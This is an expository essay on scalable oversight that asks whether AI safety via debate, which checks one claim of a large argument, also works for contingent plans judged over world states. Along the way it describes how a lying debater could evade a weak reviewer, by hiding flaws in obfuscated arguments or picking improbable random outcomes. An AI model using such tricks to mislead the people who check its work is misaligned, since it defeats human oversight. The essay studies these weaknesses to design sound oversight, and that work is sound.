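# Checking arguments and checking plans: why guarantees for trees of claims do not carry over to plans that branch over world states

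## Arguments as trees of claims, plans as rules for different world states

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot do, or cannot do well enough to tell good work from bad. Much of the research on it concerns arguments, in which an AI system makes a claim and gives reasons, and a person with less skill or less time has to decide whether the reasons hold up. A capable system may also produce a plan, which says what to do and, where the future is uncertain, what to do in each of several possible situations. Both arguments and plans can be drawn as trees. Whether a method that checks a large argument by examining a small part of it also works for a large plan depends on how the parts of each tree combine into a verdict on the whole.

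### Why a reviewer would check in parts

The reviewer is the person who must accept or reject the argument or the plan. Reviewers need a method for checking plans because they cannot tell whether a plan is good just by reading it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. At the first level, a person can do the task, such as labelling an image, and a machine can learn by imitation. At the second, people can judge an attempt even if few of them could do the task themselves, such as making a robot do a backflip through an awkward set of controls. At the third, the answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the human to detect. For example, AlphaZero is a program that plays the board game Go far above human level, and a spectator cannot judge its moves without being roughly as strong as the program. A reviewer has the same problem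 with a plan from a planner of that strength.

The usual response is to split up the work. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes iterated amplification, a training method from 2018, as relying on people's ability to safely break a complex task into smaller problems that weak AIs can solve independently. *The Open Agency Model*, which proposes organising AI systems as sets of separate components, splits up the work on plans in a related way. Several generative models produce diverse plans on request, independent mechanisms compare and evaluate them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. The plan therefore has to exist as a description outside the planner, though *The Open Agency Model* adds caveats to its claim that humans could interpret it.

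A plan can be easy to read but impossible to check case by case. In *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, Pollock imagines a table with 300 numbered blocks and a panel with 300 matching buttons. Each push costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift the matching block, and the player earns $100 for each block removed. The arm always lifts a clean block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the player gets 300 chances to push. The best plan is to push every button once. But each block can be on or off the table and greasy or clean, which gives 2^600 combinations, or about 10^180, too many for anyone to write down an action for each, let alone check them all.

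### Argument trees

An argument tree splits a main claim into subclaims, and keeps splitting those until it reaches claims the reviewer can check directly. Engineers use argument trees in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) splits a top-level claim about an AI system's safety repeatedly until every branch ends in evidence.

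Each split of a claim into subclaims needs its own defence, so the sketch attaches a side-claim explaining why the subclaims are enough to justify the claim above them. It omits the side-claim only where the subclaims logically imply that claim or could be reworded so that they do. The side-claim can be hard to defend. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a developer who argues that a system poses no cyber risk by identifying the critical ways it could do harm and showing that none of them poses an unacceptable risk. The developer must also defend the claim that the list is complete.

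A conjunctive node is a claim that holds only if every subclaim below it holds. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes the same dependence for confidence. It uses the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which defines an inference as a step from a list of premises to a conclusion. It concludes that confidence in the conclusion depends on confidence in each premise and in the justification for the step. A strong premise cannot make up for one that deserves no confidence. Debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue before a weaker reviewer, relies on this property because a critic can defeat such an argument by refuting only one subclaim.

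### Contingent plans

A contingent plan, also called a conditional plan or a policy, is a rule that assigns an action to each world state the executor may observe. A world state is one of a set of ways the world may turn out, exactly one of which will occur. In an introduction to decision theory, Thoma describes states as conditions outside the agent's control that matter for what the agent should do. For someone thinking of living on a boat, one such condition is whether the boat is seaworthy. The branch for a given state is the part of the plan that the executor carries out in that state, and the branch probability is the probability that the state occurs and the executor carries out its branch.

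Such a plan can be written as a program of nested if-then-else statements. In lecture slides by Lascarides, an agent has to make a table and a chair the same colour. It looks at both, and if they already match, it does nothing. Otherwise it opens two cans of paint and looks inside. If one can matches the chair, the agent paints the table from that can. If one matches the table, it paints the chair. If neither can matches either piece, it paints both from the first can. The planner could not have chosen one of these actions beforehand, because the choice depends on colours the agent has not yet seen. Pollock points out that an agent executing a policy can respond only to the parts of the world state it knows.

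Decision theory provides a way to value such a rule. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 work set the modern pattern, defined an action as a function from states to consequences. *Decision Problems*, a book chapter that sets out his scheme, applies it to someone travelling to an appointment. Taking the bus is worth 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, while walking is worth 1 either way. If heavy traffic has probability one-half, the bus has an expected benefit of 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.5 and is the better choice. The decision is not wrong even though half the time the passenger will be stuck in traffic and wish they had walked. A contingent plan fits the same scheme because it also yields one consequence for each state. A weighted plan is a contingent plan that the reviewer judges by probabilities or expected value, without requiring it to succeed in every state.

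### A reservoir in the storm season

The following example and its numbers are invented. An AI planner proposes a new rule for operating a reservoir through a storm season. Under the existing rule, the operators keep the water low all season, which protects against any storm but loses irrigation and power worth 15 units whatever the weather. The proposed rule keeps the reservoir fuller and adjusts releases to the storm that arrives. There are three possible world states, defined by the season's worst storm.

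| World state | Probability | Loss under the proposed rule | Loss under the existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light storm | 0.90 | 0 | 15 |
| Heavy storm | 0.09 | 10 | 15 |
| Extreme storm | 0.01 | 1,000 | 15 |

Write p(s) for the probability of state s and L(s) for the loss when the operators follow the plan in that state. The expected loss of the proposed rule is

E[L] = Σ p(s) × L(s) = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.9.

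That is 4.1 less than the existing rule costs, although the proposed rule does far worse in an extreme storm. The calculation uses the probability of each storm as the branch probability, which is right only if the operators recognise the storm they are facing and follow the matching branch. It also assumes that their releases do not affect the weather. *Decision Problems* explains that Savage's theory requires states in general to be causally and probabilistically independent of the action.

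Now take an argument from the same scene. The planner claims that the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, can pass the extreme flow. Its support consists of three subclaims:

- c1: the inflow in an extreme storm will not exceed the planner's estimate;
- c2: the spillway, with its gates open, can carry that much water;
- c3: the gates will work.

The argument holds if c1 AND c2 AND c3.

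If an inspector finds the gates rusted shut, c3 is false and the argument fails, however good the inflow estimate was. (If the inspector instead showed that the estimate was too low, the spillway might still have enough capacity, but the planner would need a new argument to show it.) If the reviewer learns that the valley below the dam will flood in an extreme storm, the planner's claim can still be true, because water released through the spillway ends up in the valley without damaging the dam. The flood is already in the table as the loss of 1,000, and the figure of 10.9 includes it.

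### Two meanings of "disjunctive"

People use "disjunctive" both for alternative world states, of which one will occur, and for alternative routes to the same goal, of which one has to work. Calling arguments conjunctive and plans disjunctive is therefore an ambiguous way to sum up the contrast between them.

*The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013), which deals with inferring an agent's plan from its actions, uses OR for alternative routes. The agent needs to carry out only one branch successfully, and the model assumes that it finishes with one branch, whether it succeeds or fails, before trying another. When the branches are alternative world states, the agent cannot try another. The weather determines which branch applies, and if the plan for that branch is bad, the operators cannot switch to the branch for a light storm.

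Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operators can lower the water through either of two outlets, and each works with probability 0.9 independently of the other. They fail only if both outlets fail, so they succeed with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Now suppose that two storms are equally likely and that the plan succeeds in each with probability 0.9. Its overall probability of success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. Adding a route makes a plan safer, whereas adding a world state gives it another situation to handle. The difficulty in carrying guarantees over from arguments to plans comes from world states.

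Diagrams of plans can mislead on this point because they often label world states AND. In AND/OR search, a standard technique for finding plans, the planner's own choices are OR nodes because one suitable action is enough. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (2018) treats each observation as an AND node because the plan has to meet its conditions after every possible observation, even though only one will occur at that point.

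*Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pimentel and Brem, 2013) uses the same kind of tree differently. Each action is an AND node and also a lottery over mutually exclusive outcomes. For example, a robot arm's attempt to pick up a block succeeds with probability 0.72 and fails with probability 0.28. The node's value is the probability-weighted sum of its outcomes' expected utilities. AND therefore means that every outcome counts toward the value, and a bad outcome lowers it without making it zero. By contrast, the slides by Lascarides require a solution to have a goal at every leaf, so a single bad leaf disqualifies the plan.

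The same diagram can represent a conjunction if the reviewer requires the plan to succeed in every state, or a weighted sum if the reviewer requires a limit on the probability of failure or a high enough expected value. The weighted sum requires more information, including probabilities. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) treats models with and without probabilities as separate approaches, and a reviewer using a model without them can compare plans only by qualitative criteria.

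### Disjunctions in arguments, conjunctions in plans

Arguments can also contain alternatives. An engineer might support c2, the claim about the spillway's capacity, with both a scale-model test and the record of an equally large flood that the spillway once passed. If either piece of evidence is enough by itself, c2 is still supported when the test is flawed, and a critic has to defeat both pieces to remove that support.

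Proof by cases is closer to a plan. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) describes how to reach a conclusion this way from three arguments: one for the conclusion under assumption a, one for the same conclusion under assumption b, and one that a or b is true. The conclusion then no longer depends on assuming either. For example, someone could argue that the dam will survive the season because it survives a light storm, a heavy one and an extreme one, and the worst storm will be one of these three. These are the same world states as in the reservoir plan, and only one of them will occur. Still, the proof needs all three cases and the claim that the list is complete. If the argument for the extreme case fails, the whole proof fails, even though extreme storms have a probability of only 0.01.

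The point extends to defeasible arguments, which hold only until a sufficient objection appears. The same paper reports Roos's view that an objection that applies in just one of the cases is enough to defeat the argument. In its example, a man called John may have acted in self-defence. If that case did not count against the argument for punishing him, the reasoning would conclude that he must be punished.

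Plans contain many conjunctions. Pimentel and Brem note that each path through a conditional plan corresponds to a traditional linear plan, a sequence of steps with no branching. In the reservoir's heavy-storm branch, the forecast must arrive in time, the operators must release enough water before the peak, and the outlet must stay clear. If any of these fails, the branch may lose more than 10. A reviewer can therefore treat "this branch will lose no more than 10" as an argument tree and attack it like any other.

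Arguments and plans differ higher up, at the node that decides the verdict. In the spillway argument, that node is an AND, so one false subclaim makes it false. In the reservoir plan, it is a sum, so a failure in the heavy-storm branch raises the total by 0.09 times the increase in L(s).

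## How debate and proof checking verify an argument by examining one part of it

A reviewer can reject the spillway argument by finding one false subclaim, but has to check all three to accept it. A serious engineering argument may rest on thousands of smaller claims. A reviewer with little time can still reach a reliable verdict on such an argument by checking only its weakest point, if someone else searches for that point.

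### One inference at a time

A mathematical proof is a list of statements, each of which must follow from earlier ones. To check a step, a reviewer needs only that statement and the ones it relies on. One invalid step is enough to reject the proof.

Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the reviewer has never seen. A critic claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. The defender replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and the two continue until they disagree about a single inference. For example, the defender might argue that free functors are unique because a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. If both sides accept the premises, a reviewer who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. The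 critic cannot then object to an earlier page, having already claimed that the first mistake was in this lemma.

Irving and colleagues expect this account to leave readers uneasy. They do not know whether people are good at judging inferences full of words they do not understand, or whether a debater could fool them with a step that only looks logical.

### One path through a debate

The two systems in a debate take turns making short statements, and the reviewer then picks the winner. Suppose one system, Alice, defends the argument, and the other, Bob, attacks c2, the claim that the spillway can carry the extreme flow. Alice supports c2 with three smaller claims: the channel is as wide as the drawings show, nothing blocks it, and the flow formula suits its shape. Bob picks the claim about blockages, Alice produces a survey, and the reviewer looks at the survey.

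If every claim in such a tree rests on three others and the tree is five levels deep, it has 3^5 = 243 claims at the bottom. Bob makes five choices and the reviewer checks one claim. Bob wants to win, so he would have led the reviewer to a false claim if he knew of one, which makes the check evidence about the other 242 claims too.

A random spot check would be much weaker. If one of the 243 claims is false, checking a single claim at random has a 1 in 243 chance of finding it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of argument with one that depends on a majority. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from the papers she counts as supporting it exposes an error with probability at least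 (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. A decisive mistake is far easier to hide in a conjunction, where every claim must be true, so the reviewer depends more on an opponent who knows where to look.

The rules also have to keep the debate on one path. In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving some of the other side's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead want the reviewer to rule against Alice if Bob refutes any one of her points, even if her other points were more persuasive. A debater who abandons a line of argument for a new one also loses.

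### Halving a long calculation

A long calculation seems harder to divide, since each step uses the result of the one before. Irving and colleagues handle this by having the defender state a result from halfway through. The opponent then says which half is wrong.

Suppose Alice supports c2 with a 1,024-step calculation of the water level as an extreme flood passes through the spillway, and she makes a mistake at step 700.

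| Round | Steps in dispute | Alice states the result after step | Bob disputes steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | 700 |

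Ten rounds of halving reduce the 1,024 steps to one. The reviewer starts from Alice's result after step 699, carries out step 700, and gets a different answer from hers.

Alice could try to hide a mistake by stating a different halfway result. This may change where the mistake is, but at least one half will still be wrong, because two correct halves would make a correct whole. If her calculation is right, she can state the true halfway result each time, and the last step will pass whichever halves Bob picks. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds. The method requires every step to have exactly one right outcome. If steps involve chance, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but very improbable together.

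### What debate can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show which problems debate can solve. They replace the human reviewer with an algorithm H that reads the question and the debate and outputs yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if the computation takes exponentially long. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an H such that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate with polynomially many statements.

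The proof rests on a formula that alternates "there is" (∃) with "for all" (∀):

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here q is the question, Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. The formula is true exactly when Alice has an opening statement such that, for every reply Bob could make, she has a further statement, and so on, with H answering yes at the end. A standard theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this form. If both play optimally, the debater who is right wins, which is Alice if the formula is true and Bob if it is false.

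Even a debate of two statements shows the benefit. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice names Alaska, then Bob names Bali. When the reviewer can compare any two destinations, Alice can be sure of winning only if she names one that no alternative beats. The reviewer ends up with the best destination without seeing the full list.

The formula is also a tree like the spillway argument, but with alternatives added. "For all" is an AND, where Bob chooses the path because he needs only one false claim. "There is" is an OR, where Alice chooses because she needs only one true claim.

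The theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for real systems. They rely on a separate claim for real systems, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep the story consistent wherever the opponent looks, because the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency to refute it. They treat this claim as one to test in each setting.

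"AI safety via debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A classifier trained to recognise a digit from six pixels was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier sided with the honest program in 88.9% of cases when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but in only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game. This supports the claim, but in a very favourable setting, since neither program could lie about a pixel. The difference between the two results also suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from committing Alice to an answer early, as the halving procedure does.

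### The honest debater's workload

Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption to make about the honest debater, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that debater to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that has it. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers single questions on request. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as a search result or a sensor reading. In the simplest version the oracle is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer to the same question.

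T is the number of steps in the calculation, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle. The notation O(…) leaves out constant factors. The deterministic case has two main results.

In Theorem 5.1, which uses the halving procedure, the debaters do O(T log T) work and the reviewer does O(S log T). The reviewer consults the oracle a constant number of times, however long the calculation is. Alice runs the calculation once, and Bob reruns parts of it that add up to O(T) steps. Keeping track of the machine's place in its memory adds the factor of log T, so an honest debater does little more work than the calculation itself requires. The reviewer has to read about log T intermediate results, each of which may be as large as S.

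Theorem 5.3 removes the dependence on S by adding cross-examination. Participants can question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the reviewer can read selected parts of the record. Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob names one step, and the reviewer reads only the entries it uses. The reviewer's work falls to O(l log T), again with a constant number of questions to the oracle. In both theorems, the honest side always wins.

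Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend their protocol for tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. Bob has to check the rest, and if the argument is too large for him to search, Alice may get away with an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

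*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the reviewer's work by the number of bits the reviewer reads. In it, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. With 1,024 gates, the reviewer reads 13 bits, ten to identify the gate and three for its output and two inputs. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and the paper estimates around 20 for an input of a million bits. The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether limited ones could keep the reviewer's work so low.

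### Why one helper is not enough

Running two debaters takes more compute than running one, and complexity theory has results in which a weak checker needs only one powerful helper, called a prover. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem by questioning a single prover it does not trust. The PCP theorem covers problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A prover can encode such a solution so that the checker can meaningfully test it by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

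Both theorems apply to calculations with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that both theorems become false once the calculation can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the single-prover methods could be adapted to human judgement, because the checker would essentially have to read the code that produces a person's judgements.

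Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 human judgements, all of which must be "yes", and Alice reports that they are, but one is "no". If the other 1,023 answers carry no information about it, the reviewer can find it only by asking that particular question. Asking 100 of the questions at random would miss it about nine times in ten. A second debater who can predict human judgements well can point to the right question, and the reviewer then has to ask only that one.

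Li and colleagues describe recent single-prover protocols that do work with an oracle, either when the oracle has a particular algebraic structure or when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong. A long conjunction doesn't meet the second condition, because one changed answer can reverse the result.

### What the guarantee uses

Several features of the argument tree make it safe to check a single leaf, a claim at the bottom of the tree.

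- Each leaf has a fixed answer. If the gates open on one test and jam on the next, the same debate could have a different winner each time, and Bob could not be sure which leaf to attack.
- The reviewer can obtain that answer. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The operators can test the gates, but c1 is about the inflow in a storm that may not come for decades. The reviewer can check the rainfall records and the arithmetic behind the estimate, which falls short of checking the inflow. The reviewer may also misjudge a leaf, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how far their results extend to an oracle that gets some questions wrong.
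- One false leaf decides the case. Bob then has to win on only one point, which is why the reviewer can ignore all the others. Arguments that pool several weak pieces of evidence do not work like this. For those, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it.

### Correct answers without convincing arguments

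All of this assumes that a correct answer has a tree the reviewer can check, but some may not. Abram Demski and Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments on Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Shah started from an assumption called weak factored cognition, which says that every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a human can verify each leaf, and can verify each higher answer once the answers below it are known to be right. The assumption also requires that the human never approve a wrong answer on the basis of correct answers below it.

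If the tree is finite and the debate can go on as long as necessary, an honest first speaker always wins. The speaker gives the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent must either concede or dispute a subanswer, and disputing one moves the debate down a level. If the opponent keeps disputing, they eventually reach a leaf, and the reviewer confirms it.

Demski objected that an answer can be correct even if no convincing argument for it exists. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of the meal survives. "Fish" is then the correct answer to what he ate for lunch that day, but no tree of arguments, however large, could establish it.

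Shah agreed that a debate about what Plato ate would not arrive at "fish". By "correct" he had meant the answer people would want from an AI system if they knew everything it knew, and the system does not know what Plato ate. The best answer is that nobody can tell, perhaps with a guess based on the usual Greek diet. If an opponent disputes this, the honest debater can challenge them to give a better answer, and they will fail. Irving and colleagues had allowed for such cases by proposing that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified.

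The reply works, but it narrows the guarantee. Shah later accepted that he had been treating an honest answer as one whose supporting arguments eventually leave the opponent with no successful objection, and Demski pointed out that many correct answers might not meet that standard. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues are similarly limited, since they cover only reasoning that a careful human could check in full, given enough time. A planner could therefore be right about the spillway and still lose the debate if no human could follow its reasons.

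Shah's proof requires Bob to attack one of Alice's subclaims, but Demski also objected that Bob might ignore them and put forward a rival argument. In Demski's example, one player proves that 2 + 2 = 4. The other claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less, and supports each false step with another false step, without end. If the debate moves into that second argument, it may never reach a leaf that the reviewer can check. Shah's remedy was to make the debaters explore both arguments in parallel, which doubles the work.

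## Choosing the standard the plan must meet

Debate lets a reviewer check one claim out of hundreds because a single false claim defeats the whole argument. Whether a single bad branch defeats a plan depends on the acceptance standard, the condition the plan must meet. The reviewer has to choose this standard before the debate starts because it determines what Alice has to prove and what Bob has to find.

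### Three standards for one plan

At least three standards are reasonable for the reservoir plan. L(s) is again the loss in state s, and 15 is the loss under the existing rule.

| Standard | Condition | Result for the proposed rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every-state standard | L(s) ≤ 15 for every state s | Loses 1,000 in an extreme storm | Reject |
| Failure limit | Probability of losing more than 100 is below 2% | 1% | Accept |
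| Expected-loss standard | E[L] < 15 | 10.9 | Accept |

The verdicts differ even if everyone agrees on every loss and probability. More skilful debaters could not resolve the difference, because it comes from what the reviewer is willing to risk.

A plan can also meet the failure limit but not the expected-loss standard, or the reverse. If an extreme storm cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would rise to 0.9 + 20 = 20.9, which is worse than the existing rule. The plan would still meet the failure limit, which depends on how often the loss exceeds 100, not by how much. Conversely, a plan that loses 101 in one season out of twenty and nothing in the others has an expected loss of only 5.05, but it breaks the 2% limit.

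### One bad state is enough

For the reservoir, the every-state standard requires the plan to lose no more than 15 in a light storm, in a heavy storm, and in an extreme storm. This is a conjunctive node, like the spillway argument. Bob names the extreme storm, the reviewer looks at the flood damage in that branch, and the plan fails. Alice cannot save it by pointing out that such storms come once in a hundred seasons, because the standard does not depend on probability.

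The check also works for plans with far too many branches to read. *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover* (Rintanen, 2011) describes a procedure that guesses a value for every uncertain fact, runs the plan with those values, and reports a failure if the plan misses its goal. Running the plan once is quick. The guess is the hard part, because the number of possible circumstances can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In a debate, Bob supplies the guess. Twenty yes-or-no uncertainties give 2^20 = 1,048,576 world states, but Bob can specify one with twenty answers, and the reviewer follows the plan through that one.

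The one-path check therefore carries over unchanged to the every-state standard, under the same conditions. Bob must be able to find a bad state, and the reviewer must be able to judge what would happen in it.

An AND/OR tree shows why Bob makes all the choices. A solution tree keeps one of the planner's options at every OR node and every possible outcome at every AND node, and every leaf meets the goal. For the reservoir, the OR node at the top offers low water or a fuller reservoir, and each option leads to an AND node with the three storms. If the goal is to lose no more than 15, low water gives a solution tree because it loses 15 in every storm. The proposed rule loses 0, 10 or 1,000 depending on the storm, and the 1,000 keeps its tree from being a solution. A planner who submits a finished plan has already chosen at every OR node, so only the AND nodes remain, and at each one Bob picks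 the outcome he expects to go badly.

### Strong and conformant plans

Researchers in automated planning use the term "strong plan" for a plan that meets the every-state standard. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso, in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, define strong planning as the search for plans that are certain to reach the goal, whatever the actions' uncertain effects turn out to be. A strong plan may branch on what the executor observes. A conformant plan must give the same guarantee without observations, so it is a fixed sequence of actions. Keeping the reservoir low all season is a conformant plan for losing no more than 15, because the operators do the same thing in any weather.

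*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) explains the idea with a puzzle. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms it. The agent cannot dunk anything while the toilet is clogged. Each dunk may clog it, and flushing clears it. The agent does not know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged at the start, and cannot check. It must end with the bomb disarmed and the toilet clear.

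The solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second package, and flush again. To verify it, Cimatti and Roveri track every situation still possible. There are four at the start, since the bomb may be in either package and the toilet may be clear or clogged. The first flush leaves two, both with a clear toilet. Dunking the first package disarms the bomb if it is there but may clog the toilet, so there are four again, and the next flush reduces them to two. Dunking the second package and flushing leaves only situations in which the bomb is disarmed and the toilet is clear.

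In their formal definition, a plan π is conformant if the agent can carry out each action in every situation that may have arisen by then, and if

Image[π](I) ⊆ G.

I is the set of possible initial states, G is the set of goal states, and Image[π](I) is the set of all states in which the plan could end. The condition is false if even one possible final state is outside G.

A plan without the opening flush would also fail, because the toilet might be clogged when the agent tries to dunk the first package. A critic could refute the plan by naming that starting state. Cimatti and Roveri call such plans "reckless" and rule them out because acting without the right conditions can be fatal. Their example is someone who starts repairing an electrical device without being sure that the power is off.

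*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines conformance as an explicit conjunction of conditions, one for each possible initial state. A sequence of actions is conformant if, for every such state, it solves the ordinary planning problem that starts from that known state.

None of these definitions uses probabilities. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) studies conformant planning when even the relative probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Haslum and Jonsson expect this when a process is too complex to model and there is no data for a statistical model, for example when other agents act independently, as in a game. A reviewer who doesn't know the probabilities may have no better option than the every-state standard.

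### When no plan works in every state

For many problems, no strong plan exists. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, give the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 otherwise, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. An agent that digs twice and then builds has a moat with probability 0.75, so it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. More steps can raise the probability, but every attempt to build can fail, so no plan with a fixed number of steps is certain to produce a castle.

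The agent could instead keep trying until the castle stands. Pistore and Roveri (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, call this kind of plan strong cyclic. It can always still finish, and if it finishes, it has reached the goal. Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, notes that several realistic problems require this kind of trial and error. Trial and error does not help the reservoir operators, because they cannot undo a flood and try again.

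Pistore and Roveri call a plan weak if it has some chance of success. In the sand castle example, building once without a moat succeeds with probability 0.25, while digging three times and then making up to two attempts succeeds with probability 0.65625. Both plans are weak, so a reviewer needs the probabilities to say which is better.

The existing reservoir rule meets the every-state standard only because the table is limited to three storms. If the reviewer added a state in which an earthquake breaks the dam, even a low reservoir would cause more than 15 units of damage, so the existing rule would fail as well. The operators would still have to follow some rule, but they couldn't use the every-state standard to choose one because every rule would fail it.

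The standard can also make the reviewer reject the better plan. The existing rule meets the standard with the original three storms, although its expected loss is 4.1 higher than the proposed rule's. If extreme storms had a probability of one in a million and light storms made up the difference, the expected loss would be about 0.9 under the proposed rule and 15 under the existing one, but the reviewer would still have to reject the proposed rule. Some reviewers may accept that. If the flood would drown people in the valley, a reviewer might refuse to trade their lives for irrigation and power, however unlikely the flood was, but a reviewer who applied this consistently would have to reject almost every large dam.

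### Counting outcomes

Suppose again that a plan has 1,048,576 world states, all equally likely. Under the every-state standard, Bob can refute the plan by showing the reviewer one state in which it fails. Under a failure limit of 2%, he needs at least 20,972 such states. If he shows only one, the plan might still work 99.9999% of the time. To prove that the plan meets the 2% limit, Alice would have to show that it works in more than a million states.

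Complexity theory has separate classes for these two kinds of question. In the class co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as one state in which the plan fails. The class PP, short for probabilistic polynomial time, covers questions about majorities. Its standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether most assignments of true and false to a formula's variables make the formula true. The answer can depend on a single assignment out of a million, so a sample may not be enough to determine it. PP contains every problem in co-NP. It probably also contains harder ones, although nobody has proved this.

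Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan without loops has a probability of success above a given threshold is PP-complete when yes-or-no facts describe the states. "Complete" means that the problem is in PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in PP. To prove that it is this hard, they turn any MAJSAT formula into a plan with one action, which sets the variables at random and then evaluates the formula. The plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when most assignments make the formula true. A fast method for evaluating plans would therefore also solve MAJSAT and every other problem in PP quickly. They add that maximising expected reward is essentially equivalent to meeting a probability threshold, so the expected-loss standard offers no easy way to avoid the counting.

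They also evaluate plans that leave the order of some steps open. One such plan for the sand castle has three digs and two attempts to build, with at least two digs before each attempt. The agent can do all three digs first or do the third between the attempts. Suppose the reviewer requires a success probability above 0.66. The classes below apply when the problem description lists its states one by one.

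| How the reviewer judges the plan | Success probability | Above 0.66? | Class | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its worst order | 0.65625 | No | co-NP-complete | One bad order refutes the plan |
| By its best order | 0.671875 | Yes | NP-complete | One good order proves the plan |
| By the average over all orders | About 0.6615 | Yes | PP-complete | No single order is enough |

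The plan is the same in each row, but the standard for judging it changes. One example is enough for a critic to show that the plan fails the worst-case standard, or for a defender to show that it meets the best-case standard. Judging the plan by its average requires counting how often it succeeds.

The same difference appears when a planner searches for a plan. Finding a conformant plan of limited length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021). In effect, a program guesses a plan and then looks for one case in which it fails. Littman and colleagues show that finding a loop-free plan with a high enough probability of success is NP^PP-complete, because the program must guess a plan and then count the cases in which it succeeds.

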